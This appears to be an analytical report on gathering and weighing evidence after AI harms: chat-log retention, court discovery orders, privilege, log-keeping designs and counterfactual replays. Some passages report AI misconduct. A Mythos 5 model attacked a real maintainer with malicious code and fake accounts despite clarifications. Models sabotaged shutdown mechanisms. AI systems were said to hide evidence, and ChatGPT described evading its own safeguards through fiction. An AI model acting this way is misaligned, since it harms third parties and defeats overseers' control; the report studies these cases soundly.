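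Retention periods have differed between consumer products. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for five years if users let it train on them, and apply a 30-day retention period to other users. That year, Google's Gemini app deleted saved activity after 18 months by default, but Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. Companies change these periods, so an investigator needs the policy that applied on the date of the conversation.

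Under Anthropic's policy, records of two identical harmful conversations from the same day could have lasted for very different lengths of time because only one of the users had agreed to let their conversations be used for training. That choice has nothing to do with how dangerous a conversation was or how likely anyone is to investigate it.

Suppose the deletion in the storage case happened on 1 March and the developer kept its logs for 30 days. If the customer's lawyer first wrote to the developer on 12 April, the developer's copy of the run would probably be gone. The storage company might have saved its own log after Tuesday's complaint, but that log would not contain any raw reasoning the developer had never sent. The lawyer should therefore write to both companies in the first week. The developer may not have to comply if it does not expect to be sued, but it would still have the records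 when the letter arrived.

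## Who can obtain conversation logs, and what does access cost in privacy?

A letter sent in time may preserve a developer's copy of a log, but anyone who wants to read another person's conversations usually needs that person's consent or a court order. The largest orders so far come from a copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers also sued, and the judges have had to decide how many conversations of people outside the case OpenAI must keep and how many the publishers may read.

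### Keeping chats that users had deleted

The publishers allege that ChatGPT repeats their articles, so its conversation logs could show how often it does. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase.

OpenAI asked for reconsideration, arguing that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the few it destroyed could add little, and that the order was made without regard for users' privacy. Wang (2025), in *Order*, refused three days later, because OpenAI's first argument relied on the assumption that the deleted chats were like the ones it kept. At a January hearing, Wang had described a hypothetical user who gets around the *Times* paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld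 the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Deletion could distort a sample considerably. Suppose users delete a tenth of all chats, and that copied articles appear in 1 of every 1,000 kept chats but 5 of every 1,000 deleted ones. The rate across all chats would be 1.4 per 1,000, so a sample of kept chats would understate the copying by more than a quarter. The logs from a single account can also be unrepresentative if a user in crisis deletes the chats they are most ashamed of.

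The order mainly reduced the privacy of people outside the lawsuit. Someone who had told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the chat could no longer rely on it being erased. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) summarises the parties' agreement that autumn to narrow the order. The agreement let OpenAI resume normal deletion from September 26, except for certain accounts. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, apart from data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The remaining data date from April to September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

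### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later offered to search that sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that this transfer of private personal information was one of the largest a federal district court had ever approved. It argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might help their case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), OpenAI also told the court that nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

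Wang refused to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI had still not shown how the order endangered its users' privacy (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had reasoned that even logs without the publishers' content could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use. That reasoning seems right, because OpenAI has called the copying of articles "a rare bug", and nobody can measure how rare it is from the copied articles alone.

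The judges relied on three privacy safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits who may see the logs and how they may use them. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but rejected a comparison with wiretaps, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). A person whose phone the police tap doesn't know that anyone is listening, while ChatGPT users choose to send their words to OpenAI. That choice doesn't extend to sharing them with a newspaper's experts, so the protective order matters more.

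The sample cannot be used to answer Wang's original question about deleted chats. It excludes deleted and temporary chats, as well as those from business accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

### The motion over missing logs

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for destroying and hiding evidence. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after Wang's order. They say that more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations disappeared before OpenAI handed over the sample, so the company substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers take that figure from an email by OpenAI's lawyers.

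The publishers also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles, even though it had tools to do so. According to the motion, the company already held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. If so, OpenAI had prepared far more chats for its own use than the number it was resisting giving the publishers. Much of the testimony behind these allegations is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot check it.

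An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in the first version of the sample. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions about five weeks later. Heavy redaction would be even more damaging in a harm case, because it could remove the name of the person a user threatened or the date the user planned to act.

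The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work substantially and systematically, tell the jury so, and award them their legal costs. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August, the company argued in court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

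The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. In March, Wang left an earlier request for sanctions undecided but ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in November.

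### When the victim did not own the account

Investigators of a death or an attack usually need only one person's conversations. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone. Obtaining the conversations is harder for a victim's family when the account belonged to the attacker.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. Soelberg had posted videos of himself scrolling through his chats, so the estate could quote some of them. Those excerpts included no discussion of killing her. The estate says OpenAI declined to provide the full history and is withholding what ChatGPT wrote to Soelberg in his last days.

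In its public response, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking, promised to review the court filings and described its work on safety, but did not explain why it had withheld the chats. In *Raine*, OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively from the log. Adams's estate could not quote the final conversations because only OpenAI had them.

The dispute is now before two courts. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal lawsuit over the same deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Either court could order disclosure, but as far as public reports show, Adams's estate still does not have the final chats.

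Courts can act much faster when someone is in danger. A woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Four days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked and to give his chat logs to her lawyers by April 17, four days after the hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). She alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged and deactivated the account in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day. The chats could show what that employee was able to read. Giving the logs only to her lawyers exposed the man less than publishing them would have.

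### Unsealing the Tumbler Ridge chats

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, where the company tried to keep her chat logs sealed.

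Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against sealing the conversations on December 3, 2026. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason to override the public's usual right to see court records. She considered a "blanket" seal especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the exchanges. In one, according to the magazine Mother Jones, ChatGPT explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction.

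Corley allowed narrow redactions. Chats that gave practical guidance on explosives and other weapons will stay out of the public file, and the parties have 14 days to discuss how to submit them under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact sexual material because the lawsuits concern how ChatGPT answered someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She set the release for December 8, so as of December 5 the court had not published anything under the order.

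OpenAI had also cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley answered that neither the police nor the province had asked for a seal, and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. This last point is less reassuring for people the shooter mentioned, such as classmates, who may not know they appear in the logs.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

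OpenAI's other argument could affect many more cases. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. Exceptions include the consent of the sender or recipient. An ordinary subpoena in a civil lawsuit is not an exception, so someone who wants an opponent's emails normally has to get them from the opponent rather than from an email provider such as Google.

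Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. An email service passes a message to somebody else, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system, which composes the reply. OpenAI therefore looks more like the recipient than the carrier, and a recipient is free to disclose a message. The best counterargument is that ChatGPT also stores old chats for its users, as a cloud storage service does. However, the Act protects stored material only if the provider is not allowed to access the contents for other purposes, and many users let OpenAI train its models on their chats.

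The ruling decided whether OpenAI had met its burden in a dispute over sealing, so another judge could reach a different conclusion after fuller argument. If courts settle on Corley's view, families will find it easier to get an attacker's chats directly from the developer, but users will lose a statutory protection against everyone else who wants their chats, including the police.

### How the police get chats

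Under the Act, American police generally need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of recent messages. Even if the Act does not cover chatbots, the Fourth Amendment may require a warrant. OpenAI's published policy is to ask for one before it discloses what users wrote. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny share of its users, but police often don't need to ask a developer because they find the chats on a phone.

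OpenAI can also contact law enforcement itself. In Florida, it contacted the FBI after a user repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The police identified her, found that he had sent her anonymous messages, and used the chats to judge whether his threats were credible. The chats were useful mainly because someone read them before an attack. The user pleaded guilty in August 2026.

People who sue can lose privacy as well. TechSpot describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father meant by a remark on a possible million-dollar settlement. His own lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. A family that sues over a chatbot can expect similar requests for the user's conversations with every other chatbot.

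### Legal privilege

A privilege lets someone keep relevant information from a court. The attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and the related work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Whether either covers a conversation with a model depends heavily on who wrote the prompts and why.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he did this without his lawyers' involvement, although he included information they had given him and later shared the reports with them. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the reports. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential,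 since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed. Work-product protection did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to prepare the reports. Rakoff suggested that he might have ruled differently if they had.

A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), an employment case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare her filings. The judge refused to make her hand over the material, treating ChatGPT as a tool and not as a person to whom she had revealed her strategy. Part of the difference between the rulings is that the plaintiff, without a lawyer, had to do the lawyer's work herself. But the rulings also disagree on whether typing something into a chatbot discloses it.

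Neither decision protects someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Sam Altman has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI should have a privilege like those with doctors and lawyers. The case for this is good when the police want to search a troubled person's chats for a minor offence, but much weaker when the user has hurt someone. The right to waive a privilege normally belongs to the person who confided and, after their death, to whoever represents their estate. Under such a privilege, the estate of Soelberg's mother could not have obtained his chats unless his own estate agreed.

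Therapist-patient privilege has exceptions, such as when a patient is dangerous to others, and any new law could copy them. The law would also need to stop a developer from using its customers' privilege to hide its own product's replies. Altman's proposal would benefit OpenAI as well as its users, since the logs are the best evidence against the company in cases like these.

### What European law requires companies to erase

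The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits what companies may keep. Under its principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under a related principle, it may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A company would find it very hard to justify keeping every chat forever in case somebody sues.

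People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse if it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim, or if another law requires it to keep the data. Suppose a user threatens to sue over a chatbot's advice about a medicine, then asks the company to erase a year of conversations. The company can keep the chats about the medicine and any others relevant to the claim, but the threat doesn't justify keeping unrelated chats about the user's marriage.

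Article 18 gives users a less familiar right. If the company no longer needs a chat but the user needs it for a legal claim, the user can require the company to store it and do almost nothing else with it. This would suit someone who suspects a chatbot has harmed them but has not yet seen a lawyer, though they would have to act before the company's usual deletion date.

The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, but it lets countries make their own rules for it. A living user can demand a copy of their chats, but in much of Europe a bereaved parent cannot rely on that right to get their child's chats and may need a court order.

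### Breaches, reviewers and re-identification

A company can leak any chat it stores. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. A title such as "Coping after a miscarriage" would reveal private information on its own.

People also read chats as part of routine business. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes a project in which contractors reviewed real conversations. OpenAI had removed usernames, but summaries from ChatGPT's memory could still give reviewers context about the person. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action over the review of chats by outsiders.

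In a separate privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented to terms that let the company disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). Sending chats to a contractor differs from giving them to an opponent in court, but a company that uses such terms to defend its own sharing has a weaker claim to be protecting its users when a court wants the chats as evidence.

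People can often be identified even after their names are removed. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chats contain far more detail than searches. Suppose a user mentions a city of 100,000 people, a job that 1 in 100 of them have, a medical condition that affects 1 in 50, and a hobby shared by 1 in 20. If these traits are unrelated, the expected number of matching people is 100,000 ÷ (100 × 50 × 20), or one.

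The risk of re-identification depends on who has the data. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer and former Federal Trade Commission privacy attorney, told Bloomberg Law that re-identification was a real worry in general but that the publishers' lawyers were very unlikely to try it. A thief who stole the same files would have a strong motive to try.

### What people might stop typing

If users expect others to read their chats, some will leave out what matters most. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week, almost none of whom will ever be part of a lawsuit. Mike Morgan, a lawyer whose firm represented the teenager in the social media case, said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things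 he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend.

There is little direct evidence on how retaining conversation logs changes what people tell chatbots. The closest comparison may be a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, which found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Reading an article is different from asking for help, and a user who avoids a chatbot might call a friend or a crisis line instead. But some would tell nobody, and the resulting harm would not appear in any log.

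### Ways to keep less

A company can reduce these costs by changing what it stores, for how long and where. Each design gives up something that an investigator might need:

| Design | What investigators lose | What users lose or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete soon, unless a flagged event triggers a hold | Chats about harm that nobody noticed in time | The most sensitive chats last longest |
| Delete the content but keep the metadata | The words themselves | Times and safety flags can still reveal a crisis |
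| Leave the only copy with the user | Chats that the user deletes, edits or locks, and the hidden instructions | Anyone who can open the device can read the chats |
| Store logs with an independent custodian | Anything the company never sent to the custodian | Another organisation could leak them |
| Keep nothing after each reply | Nearly everything, unless the operator has its own log | No company record if the chatbot harms them |

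**Short retention with a hold** deletes conversations on a short schedule unless they are flagged, so it depends on the accuracy of the flags. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations are connected to serious harm, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The company would hold 900 of the conversations connected to harm and about 100,000 others. Deleting the other 9.9 million would greatly improve privacy, but they would include 100 conversations connected to harm. Adam Raine's final image scored 0% for self-harm, so that image alone would not have triggered a hold.

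A hold should therefore cover the whole account, including earlier chats that the classifier missed, and reports from victims or relatives should also trigger one. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack, and it allegedly flagged the stalker's account about eight months before the woman sued, so a six-month hold would have expired in both cases. Two years seems a better minimum for accounts banned over violence, though a person flagged by mistake could reasonably object. The company should let users challenge a hold and should keep the held chats out of training and product research.

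The company could delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep the times, the model version, any safety flags and a hash of each message for longer. If a family later found an exported chat on a phone, investigators could hash that copy and compare the results. A match would largely dispel any suspicion that someone had edited it, though this check works only if a copy survives. The software should add a long random number to each message before hashing it and save that number with the user's copy. Otherwise, anyone with the hashes could test guesses at short messages such as "yes, tonight".

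**User-held copies** give honest users the most control, and would have been enough in *Raine*. They are close to useless against an attacker who wipes a phone, and could endanger someone whose abusive partner checks their device. They also leave out the system prompt and other text the user never saw.

**Independent custody.** Adams's estate would have gained most from an independent custodian, because a court could have ordered it to release the final chats without relying on the defendant to find them. To limit the custodian's power, the company could encrypt the logs and split the key. In a simplified example where the key is 5291, the custodian might hold 8830 and the company 6461. These add up to 15291, and the last four digits are the key. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, so a thief would have to steal from both organisations. Someone would also have to pay the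 custodian and decide which courts it obeys.

A custodian could also give researchers access to logs. Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the chats of users who have died (Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*). Their research could show whether warnings tend to weaken in long conversations, which no single family's log can establish. But the dead cannot consent, and their chats describe living relatives and friends. Researchers could run their analyses on the custodian's computers and take away only the totals, which would expose those people less than handing out copies.

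Zero retention means the company keeps nothing. This protects best against leaks, and a later court order cannot recover the logs. It suits a hospital or law firm that keeps its own secure records. If a teenager uses a chatbot alone, though, the only record of the conversation could be on a locked phone. In the storage case, zero retention by the developer would be tolerable if the storage company kept the full transcript, but the raw reasoning would be lost.

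## How much weight should each kind of evidence get?

Investigators have little official guidance on which records to believe when they conflict. Ezell and colleagues noted in August 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one. The ranking and worked example below are therefore analysis that no court or regulator has adopted.

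### Ranking the sources

The best source depends on the question. In this table, 1 marks the source that should get the most weight.

| Source | What happened? | Why did the model do it? | Did its action cause the harm? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently captured actions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Company logs, with the model's full input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| User copies | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
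| Raw chain of thought | 4 | 2 | Almost none | 4 |
| Summaries of reasoning | 5 | 5 | Almost none | 5 |
| After-the-fact accounts | 6 | 6 | Almost none | 6 |

In the storage case, the file system's log is the best evidence that the agent deleted 212 files. It is much weaker evidence of why, because a deletion looks the same in that log whatever led to it. The company's log is more useful for explaining the deletion if it includes the standing order, the saved note and the list of fifty names, since these are the suspected causes and a replay needs all of them. The company's instructions, change logs and review notes also show what the company knew and what it told the agent to do. The model's statements are almost no evidence of whether the deletion caused a loss, because that depends mostly on facts outside the model's input.

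These positions can change. An independent record loses weight if the agent could reach it. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A company log gains weight if someone outside the company holds its anchor or if a second record shows that it is complete. It loses weight if the company chose which parts to hand over. A user's copy should count for more if it is a full export that matches the company's version. If the company has deleted its version, the user's copy may be the best one left.

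A model's raw reasoning is most informative when the task was too hard to do without writing, and least informative if the developer trained the reasoning to look good. It is also easy to read too much into. In July 2026, Anthropic relied on its models' chains of thought when it first diagnosed why they had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, after being wrongly told they had no internet access. In September it reran parts of the transcripts and examined the models' activations, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

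Summaries of a model's reasoning deserve less weight than the raw text because the model that writes them can add behaviour of its own. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found refusals to continue in the reasoning summaries of 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. They think the summarising model wrote these refusals. An investigator with only the summary could conclude that the agent had objected to a task it was carrying out. A summary deserves more weight if someone has compared it with the raw text.

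A model's after-the-fact account should get more weight if it includes a detail that was in neither the question nor the model's input and that a separate record confirms. Sounding candid should not count in its favour. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess a writer's age and then explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, mentioning stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but in blind tests it was also the least accurate and most confident.

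### How a replay works

A transcript can show that the standing order was in the model's input before the deletion, but not that it made any difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that nobody can tell a cause from something that occurred alongside it by reading a finished transcript. Investigators can tell them apart with a replay, which runs the model again without the suspected cause.

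The investigator first loads the exact model version, its settings and everything it received on Monday up to the moment before the delete command. Starting there is cheaper than rerunning the whole task, and *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that full reruns can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. The investigator then runs the model many times on the unchanged input, using a copy of the folder so that nobody loses any files. Next comes a second set of runs with one suspected cause removed, then a third set with that cause restored and a different one removed. These results are invented:

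| Change to Monday's input | Runs | Runs in which the agent deleted the folder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 62 |
| Standing order removed | 100 | 58 |
| Complete file list supplied | 100 | 55 |
| Saved note replaced by an irrelevant note of the same length | 100 | 60 |
| Request reworded to "delete only the old drafts and keep everything else" | 100 | 5 |

Rewording the request cut the deletions from 62 to 5, far too large a drop to be due to chance. Removing the standing order cut them by only four, but that does not rule out the order as a contributing cause. With 100 runs in each set, the true effect of removing it could plausibly be anything from 18 fewer deletions per 100 runs to 10 more.

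The unchanged runs are essential because a model may act differently on a second try even when nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to test how well models diagnose other agents' failures. It restores the state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with the diagnosing model's correction, and lets the agent continue five times. The score is the success rate of these runs minus that of five runs that repeat the original action. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but five failures could not be repaired by any model. Even a strong model's diagnosis from a complete transcript is therefore a hypothesis to test.

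Canale and Soulis also warn that a correction can work without identifying the earliest cause. The instruction "Keep everything else" might stop the agent even if the standing order had been the main reason for the deletion.

Every other part of the input should stay where it was. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. An investigator who pasted the storage company's standing order into the chat instead of the system prompt would therefore be testing a different input.

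### A replay of a real attack

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used replay to investigate an attack during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a public software project, a real person unconnected with the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so the investigators wanted to know whether it attacked because it thought they were simulated.

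The investigators resumed the run from a summary of the model's earlier work, which the software had written to save space. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the test. Another program simulated the results of tool calls, so the model could not harm anyone. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 stated more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the investigators added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

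The model's answers were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. An investigator who had only asked whether it would attack someone it knew to be real might have blamed the whole incident on a mistaken belief. However, the samples were small, so although three in 25 is 12%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models gave answers that clearly conflicted with their behaviour. Three did so when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

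Models sometimes suspected that the tools were simulated, which could have changed how they behaved. GPT-6 Astra suspected this so often that the investigators left it out of their main comparison.

### What can prevent a reliable replay?

Sometimes the model is no longer available, as with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Tests on a successor are weak evidence about the old model. If the log omits the system prompt, every replay will lack it too, and the results may make some other cause look decisive.

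Tools can also change, and even an apparently perfect copy of the software's state may omit something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and found that restored copies behaved identically to one another at all of them. But the copies differed from the original run at 9 points when tools randomly failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and restoring it removed every difference. Investigators should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run, since copies that agree with one another could all be wrong in the same way. For models that run on a developer's servers, an exact replay may be impossible, and the investigator can only compare rates over many runs.

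Testing what causes rare behaviour takes far more runs. If the agent deletes the folder once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 replays will show no deletion. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 3,000 replays, and measuring whether removing the saved note made a difference would take many more.

### Searching thousands of logs

An investigator may also want to know whether the agent has deleted too much before. Suppose the storage company holds transcripts of 10,000 runs. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts before automating the search, choosing runs of different lengths and outcomes and including extra examples of rare but serious events. Anyone estimating a rate from this sample has to correct for the extra examples.

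Keyword search is a poor substitute for this reading. When Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that had refused a task, searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals phrased in other ways. They then used a model as a classifier. People should check such a classifier's accuracy by labeling a sample of transcripts, including some it did not flag, without seeing its results.

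Suppose a classifier flags 200 of the 10,000 runs as excessive deletions, and reviewers confirm 160 of them. The reviewers also read 500 of the unflagged runs, picked at random, and find two more. At that rate, the 9,800 unflagged runs would contain about 39 missed cases, for a total of about 200. But because this estimate rests on only two cases, the classifier could plausibly have missed between 5 and 140, so the company should report a total of between 165 and 300.

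Dubois and colleagues also recommend running the classifier more than once, making it cite the passages it relied on, and comparing its findings with other signals, such as error rates. Striking examples can illustrate a finding but should not replace the overall figures. It also helps to compare incidents with ordinary periods. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of its own incidents, which should make it easier to judge how unusual the behaviour was.

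### The file deletion in numbers

Suppose reviewers found that 30% of the agent's earlier excessive deletions came from misreading an instruction. Then 30% is a reasonable starting probability that Monday's deletion had the same cause. New evidence should change that probability according to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the agent misread an instruction than if it didn't.

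The customer asks, "What led to the deletion?" and the model answers that it misread the instruction. Suppose it would give this answer in 60% of cases where a misreading was the cause and 30% of cases where it was not, a ratio of 2. If a misreading caused 300 of 1,000 similar deletions, the model would give this answer in 180 of those 300 cases and in 210 of the other 700. The answer would therefore be right in 180 of 390 cases, or 46%.

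A quicker method is to write 30% as odds of 30 to 70 and multiply the first number by the ratio. This gives 60 to 70, which is again 46%. The percentages in the next table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of it if a misreading was the cause | Chance of it otherwise | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question; the model blames a misreading | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| "You misread my request, didn't you?"; the model agrees | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 33% |
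| Clearer wording nearly stops the deletions in a replay | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| The neutral answer and the replay together, if independent | 48% | 3% | 16 | 87% |

The leading question produces a confession more often, but the confession provides almost no evidence because the model would probably have agreed whether or not it was true. The 87% in the last row depends on the assumption that the answer and the replay could not both be wrong for the same reason. If an engineer had left the standing order out of both inputs, the answer and the replay might both point to a misreading because the real cause was missing, and 87% would be too high.

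Investigators can measure such ratios by testing the model on deletions with known causes. In a hypothetical test, an expert prepares 200 runs for a court, and the model blames a misreading in 48 of the 50 runs where that was the cause and in 52 of the other 150. The ratio is about 2.8, meaning the model is about 2.8 times as likely to blame a misreading when that was the cause as when it wasn't.

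A likelihood ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly matters, however suggestive it looks. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. Human programmers use such files too, so the file did little to show whether the maintainer was simulated or real. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model judge the tool results from 25 runs by their likelihood ratio, without showing it Mythos 5's reasoning. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. Yet as the attacks went on, Mythos 5 stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated.

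### Why rereading the log adds little

The neutral answer's ratio of 2 depends on the answer giving the investigator some new information. Suppose instead that the investigator has already used the log to reach the 30% figure, and that the model bases its answer only on rereading the same log. Given that log, the model might blame a misreading 60% of the time whatever the real cause was. The ratio is then 60 to 60, or 1, and the probability stays at 30%.

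Asking more copies of the model does not help, because they all answer from the same log. If ten copies blamed a misreading and the investigator counted each answer at a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability of a misreading would rise to 99.8%. If a different model given the same log blames a misreading just as often, the investigator should leave the ratio at 1.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

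Nobody knows whether a ratio is 8 or 6, so presenting a figure like 87% to a jury as a measurement would make a guess look scientific. The calculation is still useful if the investigator uses ranges. If the replay's ratio is between 3 and 15, the probability is between 56% and 87%. If the leading question's ratio is between 1 and 1.3, the probability is between 30% and 36%. Even at the low end of its range, the replay is much stronger evidence than the leading question.

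The starting probability needs the same treatment. Someone who started at 10% would reach only 47% after the replay. If two investigators write down their numbers, they can see whether they disagree about the replay or about how common misreadings are. An investigator who just calls the model's answer "fairly persuasive" has also given it a weight, but one that nobody else can check.

### Should investigators ignore self-explanations?

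Another objection is that self-explanations do more harm than good, because a fluent confession can persuade people far more than its ratio of 2 justifies. This is a good reason not to present them to a jury as proof of the cause, but investigators can still use them to decide what to test.

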